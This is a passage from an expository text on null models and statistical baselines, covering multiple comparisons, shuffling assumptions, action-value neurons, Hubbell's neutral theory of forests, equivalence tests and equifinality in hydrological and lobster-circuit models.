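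Z does not fully solve this problem, because it also grows with the amount of data. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. In 100 tosses, a fair coin's share of heads has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so 51% gives Z = 0.2. In a million tosses, the standard deviation is 0.05 points, so the same 51% gives Z = 20, even though the coin is no more biased. A report should therefore also give the difference in its original units. If a probe reads tense correctly 71% of the time from a trained network and 70% from random ones, a reader needs to know that the gap is one point, even if Z is 10.

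### Many tests at once

Testing species pair by pair avoids the dilution that weakened the early studies of island birds, but it requires many tests. Gotelli and Ulrich point out that 50 species form 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs. If the species are all independent, a test at the 1% level will pick out about 12 pairs, which could involve as many as 24 of the 50 species. With 500 species, there are 124,750 pairs and about 1,248 false positives. Each species would appear in about five of these on average, and a researcher could propose a competitive explanation for almost any species.

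The best-known demonstration of this problem is the dead salmon from the first section. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed the fish 15 photographs for ten seconds each, with rests between. They compared the signal during photographs and rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides space. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

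At that threshold, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives, so 16 is not very surprising. The cluster would be stronger evidence if errors in neighbouring voxels were independent. But the standard processing had blurred the image, which makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false positives tend to come in clumps. Bennett and colleagues concluded that a strict threshold combined with a minimum cluster size was an inadequate safeguard.

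They tried two proper corrections. One controlled the familywise error rate, as Bonferroni does. This is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The other controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The second is more lenient and suits a search for candidates to study further. Neither left any active voxels, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

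*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same mistake on purpose, using a BERT model with random weights. It correlates many components of the activations with the sentiment (positive or negative) of 300 sentences from film reviews, and marks every correlation with p < 0.05. Some components seem to respond to sentiment, although the network has learned nothing. The paper treats this as an easy case because these weak correlations should disappear after correction for multiple comparisons.

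For species pairs, Gotelli and Ulrich suggest testing the whole matrix first and then the individual pairs with adjusted p-values. The same order is sensible for networks, where a researcher could first test whether any layer differs from the random networks and only then test which layers do.

### What shuffling assumes

Shuffling treats the real data as one of many equally likely arrangements. This is true only if the shuffled items are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of the data when the mechanism is absent. Coin tosses are exchangeable, but daily temperatures are not, because warm days tend to follow warm days. Shuffled temperatures would therefore vary more from one day to the next than real ones do.

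Correlation in space causes the same problem. Gotelli and Ulrich generated a random table of 20 species on five sites, and the C-score correctly showed no structure. They then placed five copies of the table side by side to make 25 sites. This added no information, but the same test now indicated that the species strongly avoided each other (p < 0.001), because the swap algorithm treated the 25 sites as independent. Neighbouring squares on a map duplicate each other to a lesser degree, since they usually have similar habitats and share many species.

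Text has this problem too. Suppose a researcher records the activations for every word in 500 sentences, labels each word with the tense of its sentence, then trains a probe on some of the words and tests it on the rest. Words from the same sentence share a label, but shuffling the labels word by word to make a baseline breaks this pattern. A probe could then beat the baseline by recognising which sentence a word came from and recalling the label of its neighbours, without using any information about tense. Shuffling the labels of whole sentences instead fixes this, because the shortcut is then available in both the real and the shuffled data.

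### Neurons that seemed to encode value

Correlation in time has cast doubt on a large body of work in neuroscience. Many researchers believe that an animal chooses between actions by estimating the reward it can expect from each, called the action value, and that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent these estimates. The usual evidence comes from experiments in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two options while the chances of reward change every so often. Researchers estimate the action values from the animal's choices with a simple learning model. After each choice, the model moves the value Q of the chosen action a fraction α of the way towards the reward R:

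new Q = Q + α(R − Q).

They then test whether a neuron's firing follows one of the two values from trial to trial. Such studies had classified roughly 10–40% of striatal neurons as action-value neurons.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) applied the standard analysis to neurons that could not have represented the action values being tested. Some were simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. Others were real neurons from unrelated experiments, paired with action values from a simulated task.

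| Neurons | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, drifting at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey (89 neurons) | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats (39 neurons) | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, matched with unrelated values | 43% |
| Expected by chance | just under 10% |

The basal ganglia are a group of regions that includes the striatum. The chance level is nearly 10% because the analysis tests each neuron against two values at the 5% level.

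The false positives arise because action values and firing rates both change slowly. Over a few hundred trials, two slowly changing quantities will often rise or fall together. The standard test treats each trial as independent, so it counts one such coincidence as dozens of separate agreements. Collecting more data does not help. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives did not fall, because a weaker correlation is enough for significance when there are more trials. With random drift, the share can even rise.

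They also simulated neurons that did encode an action value, and the standard analysis identified 42% of them, the same share as among randomly drifting neurons. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first section's rule for weighing evidence is therefore 1, so a positive result in this simulation was no evidence that a neuron encoded value.

Their first remedy is to shuffle whole sessions. A neuron that encodes action values should follow the values from its own session more closely than those from other days. The researcher compares the neuron's firing with the values from every session, and the results from the other sessions form the null distribution. This keeps the slow changes in both the firing and the values, and removes only the link between them. False positives among the drifting neurons fell to the chance level of about 10%, but the test detected only 29% of the genuine action-value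 neurons. In recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, at a threshold where chance alone would give about 2%.

The drop shows that the original 32% was poor evidence, but not that the neurons are absent, because a test that misses most genuine cases in a simulation may also miss them in a rat. Showing absence would take an equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is smaller than some stated size. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore conclude only that better experiments are needed to establish the claim.

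Their second remedy is to design the experiment so that exchangeability holds. The experimenter mixes four colour-coded conditions at random from trial to trial, instead of keeping the reward probabilities fixed for a long block, and compares firing with the true probabilities after the animal has learned them. In simulations, this design detected 59% of genuine action-value neurons and misclassified only 8.5% of the drifting ones.

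Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raise another problem with the statistic that no method of shuffling solves. An animal could learn which action to prefer without estimating the value of either. Its neurons might then encode only the probability of choosing each action, but this probability is correlated with the estimated action values. When they simulated such neurons, the standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that the neurons encode action values.

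### The reply, and later work

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain with four stricter tests:

- pairing each neuron with behaviour from other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done
- pairing it with simulated behaviour from a learning model fitted to the same animal
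- splitting its firing record into waves of different frequencies, shifting each wave by a random amount and adding them together again, which keeps the slow drift but moves its peaks
- a version of the wave method that also keeps the original distribution of spike counts

On simulated neurons without value signals, all four tests had a false positive rate of about 5%, as intended. On the real recordings, the last three detected significant numbers of action-value neurons in every area except one part of the striatum. The session-shuffling test detected fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including elsewhere in the striatum.

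Shin and colleagues suggest that shuffling sessions may be too strict a test for experiments like theirs. The better option switched sides at the start of every block, and blocks were always about 40 trials long, so the action values in different sessions tended to move together or in opposite directions. A neuron that truly encoded value in its own session would also match the action values from many other sessions, and so would not stand out. The baseline kept part of the effect under test, as the range rule did in the dispute over island birds.

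The two groups disagree about whether an older safeguard works. It adds the neuron's firing on previous trials to the analysis. Shin and colleagues found that this reduced false positives to chance level, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that it did not. The difference may come from the simulated neurons. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, neurons kept 80% of any deviation in firing rate from one trial to the next, so only about a tenth remained after ten trials. A random walk does not tend to return to its earlier level, and the last few trials reveal little about drift over a hundred. Shin and colleagues matched their simulations to the typical correlation between successive trials in their recordings, which makes the simulations more realistic for their data, but that measure could miss slower drift.

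The reply makes it likely that some neurons carry signals related to action value, because the result held up in several tests with different weaknesses. It gives less support to a distinct class of action-value neurons, because many of the neurons that Shin and colleagues identified also responded to the sum or difference of the two values. The share that responded to action value alone ranged from 0% to 23% across areas.

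Later researchers have taken the warning about drift seriously. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* notes that even slight movement of the recording probes can make unrelated signals appear significantly correlated. For the side on which a stimulus appeared, it takes its null distribution from artificial sessions. Another approach is to intervene. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports recordings of 5,109 units in the mouse striatum and concludes that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to create action-value signals in some of those units. This is more direct evidence about cause, although identifying those signals still relied on values estimated from a learning model.

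### Testing the test

The drifting neurons exposed a bad test because everyone knew that they encoded nothing. Gotelli and Ulrich propose that ecologists do this routinely, before applying any new statistic or randomisation to real data. Their procedure is as follows:

1. List the candidate statistics and the candidate randomisations. Each pairing of the two is a separate test.
2. Generate artificial random data in which species settle independently of one another. Make some species common and others rare, and some sites richer than others, as in nature.
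3. Generate artificial structured data. One way is to start with a perfectly organised table and add increasing amounts of noise. Another is to start with a random table and insert a few pairs of species that avoid each other, which shows whether the test can find a small effect among many unrelated species.
4. Run every test on both kinds of data and count how often it rejects the baseline.
5. Discard tests that reject more than 5% of the random tables, and those that miss half or more of the structured ones.
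6. Check whether the remaining tests can tell different patterns apart, such as nestedness and avoidance.
7. Apply the best of them to the real data.

Gotelli and Ulrich acknowledge that the results depend on how one makes the artificial data. Molina and Stone (2019), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, consider this a fatal flaw. They examine a 2010 benchmark in which Ulrich and Gotelli combined 14 randomisation algorithms with six statistics to make 84 tests, and used a fifteenth algorithm to generate the random tables. A test that used the fifteenth algorithm for its randomisations would reject those tables exactly 5% of the time, whatever the statistic, and would therefore do very well. If ecologists have good reason to think that this algorithm describes communities without competition, they should use it and ignore the other 14. Otherwise, they have no reason to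 judge the others by their resemblance to it.

Molina and Stone also object to calling these rejections false positives. A false positive occurs when a test rejects data that its own baseline generated, which happens 5% of the time by definition. The artificial tables came from a different process, so a test that rejects them correctly detects a difference. Choosing the tests that reject the fewest tables may therefore favor insensitive tests. Molina and Stone recommend choosing a baseline for biological reasons and the statistic with the most power against a plausible alternative, then relaxing one assumption at a time to see how quickly the error rate rises.

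Their argument about circularity is a convincing objection to ranking tests, but a less convincing one to discarding them. An ecologist wants to know whether species compete, and a test that often rejects the null hypothesis for realistic communities without competition will mislead them, whatever the error is called. The standard analysis of action values failed on simulated neurons that followed a random walk, and also on real neurons from the motor and auditory cortex, whose activity nobody had designed. Failure on several kinds of data that lack the mechanism is a good reason to abandon a test, but success on one kind, such as neurons whose drift fades within ten trials, shows only that the test can handle that kind.

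## What follows when the data match a randomised baseline

In most forests a few tree species are common and many are rare. Ecologists traditionally explained this by niches, the conditions and resources that suit each species best. On this view, a common species is one that competes well where it grows. In 2001 the ecologist Stephen Hubbell published a theory that leaves out all such differences between species. It closely fitted the tree counts from a well-studied forest in Panama, and he and others concluded that chance mattered more there than competition.

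### Hubbell's neutral model

In Hubbell's model every individual, whatever its species, has the same chance of dying, reproducing, migrating and giving rise to a new species. Ecologists call this assumption neutrality. The local community, such as a forest plot, always has J trees. Around it lies a much larger metacommunity of J_M trees, which supplies immigrants. The plot changes one tree at a time:

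1. A random tree dies.
2. With probability 1 − m, the offspring of a random local tree takes its place.
3. With probability m, an immigrant takes its place. The more common a species is in the metacommunity, the more likely the immigrant is to belong to it.

The metacommunity works similarly, except that new species arise there with a small probability ν. The fourth parameter, θ = 2J_Mν, measures the metacommunity's diversity.

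Suppose a species has 60 of 100 trees and no immigrants arrive. It is as likely to lose a tree (60/100 × 40/99) as to gain one (40/100 × 60/99), so its numbers change at random until it has all the trees or none. This process is called drift, and only immigration and new species can replace the diversity it removes.

The model predicts how many species there should be at each level of abundance. Let φₙ be the expected number of species with n trees in the metacommunity, and let each tree reproduce at rate b and die at rate d. At equilibrium, as many species grow from n trees to n + 1 as shrink from n + 1 to n, so

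n b φₙ = (n + 1) d φₙ₊₁.

The solution is φₙ = θxⁿ/n, where x = b/d is slightly less than 1. This curve is called the log series. With θ = 47, about 47 species have one tree, 24 have two and 16 have three. In *Neutral Theory and Relative Species Abundance in Ecology*, Volkov, Banavar and colleagues also derived the curve for a local plot. That curve has fewer rare species than the log series, because rare species die out more easily and take longer to return.

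Volkov, Hubbell and colleagues fitted this curve to 21,457 trees of 225 species in a 50-hectare plot on Barro Colorado Island, Panama. The data fixed the number of trees and species, which left one parameter to adjust, and the best fit had m = 0.1 and θ = 47.2. They compared it with the lognormal, which is bell-shaped when abundance is on a logarithmic scale and had three adjustable parameters. The chi-square statistic, which measures the gap between a curve and the counts, was 3.20 for the neutral model and 3.89 for the lognormal, so the neutral model fitted slightly better with fewer parameters. However, the lognormal did slightly better for a forest at Pasoh in Malaysia, and they warned that such fits are not an adequate test of the theory.

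### From "not rejected" to "chance dominates"

Condit, Chisholm and Hubbell (2012), in *Thirty Years of Forest Census at Barro Colorado*, argued that interactions between species and differences in niche may exist in the forest but do not appear to increase the number of tree species. In addition to fitting a curve, they calculated how quickly new species would have to arrive to maintain the plot's 291 species, and found that enough did arrive over six census intervals. This is good evidence that immigration could maintain the diversity of a neutral forest, but it does not measure how much interactions contribute to diversity in the real one.

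The general form of the argument is:

1. The neutral model leaves out competitive differences between species, so it is the right baseline for testing whether competition matters.
2. The model fits the abundances, so the data do not reject it.
3. Therefore chance and history, rather than competition, are the main causes of the abundances.

The philosopher William Bausman, whose 2018 criticism Zhang cites, traces the mistake to a confusion between two tasks. One is to test whether a process matters at all to a kind of pattern. If a model with competition and a model without it both reproduce the usual mix of common and rare species, the first model's success is no longer a reason to believe that competition matters to that mix. The second model only needs to show that the pattern can arise without competition, so nobody has to believe it.

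The other task is to work out how much each of several processes contributes when everyone accepts that they all act. Bausman's example is planetary motion. A planet with no force on it would move in a straight line, so its departure from a straight line measures the pull of gravity. The method works only because the law of inertia correctly describes what the planet would do without gravity.

The argument about forests starts as a test of whether competition matters but ends with a conclusion about how influence is divided among processes. The test can show only that these abundances do not support competition. Dividing influence requires evidence that births, deaths and migration work as the model describes, and that they would produce the observed abundances without competition. The model ignores species differences, but that is not evidence for either. Doing one task after the other does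 not help, because the first casts doubt on whether competition acts and the second assumes that it does.

The change is easy to miss in Hubbell's own work. In 1979 he used an early version of the model only to argue that a species could become common without being a better competitor. In 1996 John Terborgh and colleagues objected that the same species were the most common in five Peruvian forest plots, which seemed unlikely under drift. Hubbell replied in 2001 that the plots lay in one river valley, so migration would make the same species common in all of them. But those species were even more dominant than the model predicted, and he used the excess to estimate that the most common species had a 6% fitness advantage. For the migration argument, the model only had to be a possible explanation, but the 6% estimate is correct only if the model accurately describes a forest without competition.

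Rosindell, Hubbell and colleagues (2012), in *The case for ecological neutral theory*, later accepted that neutral theory cannot be a null hypothesis and an approximation at the same time. Gotelli and McGill, in *Null versus neutral models*, blame some of the controversy on a failure to separate these roles. They explain that geneticists have an easier time because some changes in DNA leave the resulting protein the same, so the rate of those changes shows how fast genes change by chance. A higher rate among changes that alter the protein is evidence of natural selection. Ecologists have found no comparable way to measure drift on its own.

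### Forests with niches can look neutral

Suppose a large forest has wet ground and dry ground, and no species can live on both. Within each habitat the species are equivalent, with θ = 20 on wet ground, θ = 27 on dry ground and the same x. The expected number of species with n trees is

20xⁿ/n + 27xⁿ/n = 47xⁿ/n.

A forest with no niches and θ = 47 has exactly the same curve. Soil determines where every tree in the first forest can live, but nobody could infer that from a list of abundances, however long.

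By 2005 Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala had found in simulations that forests with real species differences could have nearly neutral abundances. Chisholm and Pacala (2010), in *Breaking the link between species diversity and ecosystem function*, then proved that the curve from a model with strong niches approaches the neutral one as diversity increases. They concluded that neutral theory is useful for predicting broad patterns in diverse communities but cannot show that niches are absent. Like the wet and dry forest, their model has separate niches that each behave neutrally. *Independent species in independent niches behave neutrally* criticises the result as an artefact, and it may well not extend to niches that overlap. Even so, one such model is enough to show that a forest with niches can produce a neutral curve.

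*The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity* derives the same log series as Hubbell from the opposite assumption, ignoring all similarities between species rather than all differences.

The neutral model is also flexible enough to fit different patterns of species abundance. *Invariance in ecological pattern* (2019) attributes the model's success to its ability to produce both the log series and a shape close to the lognormal. Researchers can rarely measure migration and speciation rates directly, so they usually choose the values that fit best. Gotelli and McGill point out that this makes the test less likely to reject the model when it is false. They describe one exception, where Robert Ricklefs estimated the size of the metacommunity for tropical American trees and combined it with Hubbell's θ. The model then predicted that an average species would die out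 after only nine generations.

Comparisons with the lognormal have not favoured the neutral model overall. Gotelli and McGill report that the neutral model often fits worse, sometimes fits better, and is rarely significantly better. Alroy, in *What's really happening on the Barro Colorado Island 50 ha forest plot?*, ran a harder test on the Panamanian forest with 244,003 stems as thin as 1 cm. He fitted four curves to each one-hectare square and used them to predict the counts in neighbouring squares. Most of the 172 comparisons had no clear winner, but a new curve of his own clearly beat the other three 38 times, the lognormal did so 7 times, and the neutral curve never did.

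Alroy concludes that the forest is not strictly neutral, and his results give good reason to doubt that the neutral curve describes it exactly. His own model gives each species a different underlying abundance, which he suggests may reflect its traits. But a better fit does not establish that traits determine abundance, for the same reason that the earlier fit did not establish drift.

### What the test could have detected

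A match is informative only if a forest with competition would probably have failed to match. Al Hammal, Alonso and colleagues (2015), in *When Can Species Abundance Data Reveal Non-neutrality?*, estimated how probable this was. They simulated forests with known departures from neutrality, and adjusted them to have the same number of trees, number of species and overall diversity as real plots. They then tested each simulated forest for neutrality at the 5% level. In one set of simulations, species competed less with other species than with their own kind. In another, some species were simply fitter than others. The metacommunity had either log-series abundances, as in the neutral model, or equal numbers of every species. For forests like Barro Colorado, the results were:

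| Departure from neutrality | Metacommunity | Power (probability of rejecting neutrality) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Log series | 0 to 0.02 |
| Competition | All species equally common | 0.10 |
| Fitness differences | Log series | 0 to 0.02 |
| Fitness differences | All species equally common | 1.00 |

Power to detect competition was low even when the competition was strong. This kind of competition evens out the abundances, so a simulated forest needs more immigrants from the log-series metacommunity to become as uneven as the real one. As the strength of competition rose from 0.1 to 10, the share of new trees that were immigrants had to rise from 24% to 60%, so the forest looked increasingly like the metacommunity, which has a neutral curve.

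A neutral forest passes the test about 95% of the time, and a forest with competition passes 98% of the time when the test's power against it is 0.02. The ratio is 0.97, so by the first section's rule for weighing evidence, a match in the real forest hardly changes the odds between them. The last row of the table covers a metacommunity of equally common species, where the estimated power is 1.00 with a lower confidence limit of 0.975. Such a forest would match at most 2.5% of the time, so a match favours neutrality over this alternative by a factor of at least 38. A match is therefore strong evidence only against the less plausible alternative, since Al Hammal and colleagues acknowledge that a metacommunity of equally common species has little empirical support.

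Other measurements from the same forest can show effects that are not visible in species abundances. *Soil nutrients influence spatial distributions of tropical trees* compares maps of more than 500,000 trees in three tropical American forest plots, including Barro Colorado, with maps of ten plant nutrients. It uses simulations of neutral dispersal as the baseline. Between 36% and 51% of species had strong associations with soil nutrients that neutral dispersal could not explain.

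Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, recommend measuring how fast populations grow when they are rare. If a species limits its own growth more than it limits other species, it should grow faster when it is rare. In one of their models, two annual plants each multiply tenfold a year without competition, and each suffers 95% as much from a neighbour of the other species as from one of its own. A rare species then multiplies by 10/(1 + 0.95 × 9) = 1.047 a year, so it grows by 4.7% a year. If the two kinds of neighbour had equal effects, it would multiply by exactly 1 and have no tendency to recover.

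### Whether randomness comes first

In 1979 Strong, Szyska and Simberloff proposed that ecologists give "logical primacy" to the hypothesis that a community's features are apparently random, and test every other hypothesis against it. They argued that fitting the data does not support a theory of competition until ecologists have excluded randomness. Connor and Simberloff's test of island birds followed this principle, and Hubbell later wrote that when a neutral model fits the data acceptably, the burden of proof shifts to those who want a more complex theory.

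In 1985 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen objected to treating a null hypothesis as something to accept until someone disproves it. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who probably introduced the term, had held that an experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never establish it. In 1986 Peter Sloep added that statistical tests need hypotheses that exclude each other, while random colonisation and competition can overlap. Zhang replies that the two do exclude each other as explanations of the same separated birds. But they are not the only possible explanations, because predators or different habitats could also keep birds apart. Zhang is right if each hypothesis is meant to be the whole explanation, but Sloep is right if each is meant to be only part of it, because competition could separate some pairs and chance others.

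Zhang, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, argues that the simplicity of a random explanation is not in general a reason to prefer it, and that ecologists would need grounds for expecting the simpler explanation to be true of birds on islands. For forests, there may even be grounds for expecting it to be false. *Different but equal* (2010) argues that neutrality is highly improbable from the start, because species that live together usually differ in fitness. A supporter could reasonably reply that the neutral model only has to be approximately right, but this changes the question from whether the data reject neutrality to how far the forest departs from it.

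Strong and Simberloff were right that a pattern which arises just as easily without competition is not evidence of competition. But it is not evidence for chance either, so neither explanation should be accepted by default. Zhang adds that ecologists can support competition with experiments or field observations, without rejecting a random model. Zhang also quotes Simberloff denying that he was arguing against competition: "All I've been addressing is the canons of evidence".

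When a baseline matches the data, the pattern no longer supports the proposed mechanism. Zhang compares this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, in which people move only if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In the model, mild preferences are enough to produce strong segregation. A segregated map is therefore not enough to demonstrate extreme prejudice, though the model does not show that real cities are free of racism. Similarly, the neutral model's fit removes one argument for competition in Panama but does not weaken any evidence from soils or growth rates.

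### Showing that a difference is negligible

Suppose, as in the previous section, that a probe reads tense one percentage point more accurately from a trained network than from random ones. A researcher may want to claim that training made no meaningful difference, which is a stronger claim than that there is no evidence of one. A p-value above 0.05 cannot support the stronger claim. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a real difference can also be non-significant if there are too few data or they vary too much.

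An equivalence test can show that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, although no test can prove that it is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100 mm scale, where patients start to say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 mm. The margin can also come from earlier results. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures*, on brain responses to the heartbeat, uses 0.19 standard deviations, taken from the lowest confidence limit in a review of published effects.

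Suppose the researcher decides that a difference under 2 percentage points would not matter. The test has two parts, one to reject a true difference of −2 or lower and the other to reject a true difference of 2 or higher. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the difference is within the margin. With a roughly normal estimate, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, lies entirely between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each part of the test allows a 5% error on its own side.

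| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 to 1.82 | Within the margin |
| 1 | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.18 to 3.82 | Larger than the margin |

In the first row, the difference is also significantly above zero, at two standard errors (p = 0.046). Both results can hold because training can have a real effect that is too small to matter. The second row has the same difference, but its interval includes both zero and values well above the margin. Someone who ran only the usual test would find p = 0.62 and might wrongly report that training had no effect.

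The second study was uninformative because it had too little power. With a standard error of 2, the usual test would detect a true difference of 2 points only 17% of the time, compared with 98% for a standard error of 0.5. The study could not have passed the equivalence test, since its 90% interval is 6.6 points wide and has to fit within a range of 4. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of about 0.68, which usually takes almost nine times as much data as a standard error of 2. This calculation is best made before the experiment and reported with the result.

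The calculation needs a standard error for the real system, which researchers can get by training several networks and testing many sentences. This is harder for an archipelago because, as Zhang notes, it gives only one value to compare with thousands of random ones. The spread of the random values shows how much the baseline varies, not how precisely the real effect was measured. Researchers can instead add the mechanism to simulated data at increasing strengths, as Al Hammal and colleagues did, and report which strengths the test would usually detect. A match is then evidence against those strengths, but not against weaker ones.

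Even a difference of exactly zero shows only that the data and the baseline match on that statistic. The forest with wet and dry ground has the same abundance curve as a neutral forest, so it would pass any equivalence test on that curve despite its niches. To claim that a mechanism is absent, a researcher also needs a reason to think that the mechanism would have changed the statistic by more than the margin. For the probe, passing the test would show that training made tense hardly any easier to read from that layer. The network could still have learned to use tense if tense is already almost as easy to read from random networks.

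## What follows when the data match a simulated mechanism

A simulation that reproduces a pattern shows that its mechanism is enough to produce that pattern. This is useful if someone has claimed that the mechanism could not do so, as was the case with Hubbell's neutral model. But the real system may still work differently, because another mechanism, or the same one with other settings, might match the data equally well (equifinality).

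### Equifinality and identifiability

The idea of equifinality goes back to the biologist Hans Driesch, who in 1891 separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a complete but smaller larva. Ludwig von Bertalanffy later made equifinality part of his general systems theory. Researchers who study landforms also use the term, because different processes and histories can produce similar landscapes.

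It is easy to confuse equifinality with a shortage of data. Suppose a hydrologist predicts the daily flow of a stream, Q, from the rain in a gauge, R:

Q = c × g × R.

Here c is the share of the valley's rain that reaches the stream, and g corrects for the gauge catching more or less rain than the valley as a whole. Suppose R is 100 units every day and flow measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 10.

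If the hydrologist knows that g is 1, the only difficulty is a shortage of data. The predicted flow is 50 if c is 0.50 and 52 if c is 0.52, and one day's measurement is too noisy to distinguish them. Over 400 days, the average error has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the difference becomes clear.

If g is unknown, more days of data do not help separate it from c. The settings c = 0.5 and g = 1 predict a flow of 50, and so do c = 0.4 and g = 1.25. Statisticians would say that c and g are not identifiable, meaning that different values can give the same probability distribution for the data. The hydrologist needs a new kind of measurement, such as readings from more gauges around the valley, to estimate g directly.

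Whether data can identify a mechanism therefore depends on what someone measures. A researcher could not tell the forest with wet and dry ground from a neutral one using a list of abundances, but could do so using a map of the trees and the soil.

### Many models of one river

A rainfall-runoff model is a program that predicts a stream's flow from rainfall records. It has parameters, such as how much water the soil can hold, that nobody can measure for a whole valley. Hydrologists therefore calibrate the model by adjusting the parameters until its predictions resemble past flows. They traditionally looked for the best setting and treated it as the true one.

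Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argued that hydrologists should stop doing this. When they try many model settings, they commonly find good fits across the whole range, and the best one changes with the period of data. Errors can also compensate for one another. For example, models often predict too little flow at the end of a dry spell. A hydrologist who adjusts the rainfall record could correct this by adding rain. That would leave too much water in the soil, which the hydrologist could then offset by removing rain from later storms. The flows would fit, but the adjustments might have little to do with real errors in the rain gauges.

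In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley had introduced a procedure for keeping many models at once, called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation, or GLUE. It usually works as follows:

1. Choose a feasible range for each parameter.
2. Draw a large number of parameter sets at random from those ranges.
3. Run the model with each set and score how well it reproduces the observed flows.
4. Reject the sets that score below some threshold. Beven calls the remaining ones behavioural.
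5. Weight each remaining set in proportion to its score, and use all of them to make predictions.

Suppose three sets survive with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the sets predict peaks of 90, 100 and 130 cubic metres per second for the next flood, the hydrologist reports this range, with 75% of the weight at 100 or below, instead of only the 90 predicted by the highest-scoring set.

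Statisticians objected that the scores and the threshold are subjective. If the hydrologist had rejected every score below 0.6, the highest prediction would have dropped from 130 to 100 for no reason to do with the river. The weights are not true probabilities either. A proper likelihood is the probability of the data under the model, which requires an explicit account of the model's errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², then over T days the likelihood of a parameter set is roughly proportional to

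(σ²)^(−T/2).

Beven replied that GLUE can use this formula when its assumptions are justified, but in hydrology they rarely are. The formula assumes that the model is correct and that its errors are simple measurement errors. It then gives the best setting far more weight than others that are nearly as good. With ten years of daily flows, a setting whose error variance is just 1% larger comes out about 77 million times less likely. This would be reasonable if the 3,650 errors were independent, but a model that predicts too little flow today will probably do so tomorrow. The formula can include such correlations, but Beven warns that a flexible description of the errors may conceal faults in the model.

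He also proposed a stricter way to reject models. Before running the model, the hydrologist decides how far each prediction may be from the observation. This margin should allow for measurement error and for slight differences between what the model predicts and what the instrument measures. For example, the model may predict the average moisture in several square metres of soil, while the instrument measures it at one point. A parameter set fails if any of its predictions falls outside the margin.

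Under this rule every model can fail, as has sometimes happened. Beven cites a 1996 study in which all parameter sets failed 10 of 13 limits, and a study of algae in a Dutch lake in which the researchers had to widen their limits by 50% before any run of their simplest model passed. In an early example from 1968, the geophysicist Frank Press tested five million random models of the Earth's interior against its mass, its moment of inertia, the travel times of seismic waves and 97 of the periods at which the planet vibrates. The standard model of the time failed, and six of the random models passed, three of which Press discarded as implausible.

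The statisticians were right that GLUE's weights are not probabilities, and Beven accepts that its prediction ranges will not necessarily contain a stated share of future observations. But for a claim about mechanism, the weights matter less than what the surviving models have in common. The flow data support the claim that water travels mainly through the soil if it does so in all of these models, but not if it travels mainly over the surface in half of them, however well the best one fits. Beven still defends this emphasis on rejection, and in the subtitle of *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* (2018) he calls falsifying models "still a really good idea".

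Better measurements may not solve this problem. Beven says it matters little for short-term flood forecasts, which forecasters can correct as new data arrive. He is less optimistic about understanding how a valley works, because hydrologists cannot yet confirm by measurement, without significant uncertainty, that the water entering a valley equals the water leaving it plus the change in storage. Measuring at more places within a valley has helped disappointingly little, because each place may need its own parameter values, and new data narrow down the possibilities only if they remove more unknowns than they add.

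### Twenty million lobster circuits

Neuroscientists have counted how many versions of a small circuit behave alike. The circuit belongs to a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker group of neurons, a neuron called LP and a group called PY fire bursts in that order. Researchers know which neurons connect to which, but not how strong the connections are or how excitable each neuron is.

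Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like real neurons in isolation. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to control the receiving neuron almost completely. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

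They then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters. For 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, they defined the normal range as the lobsters' mean plus or minus two standard deviations.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Right order and all 15 features in the normal range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

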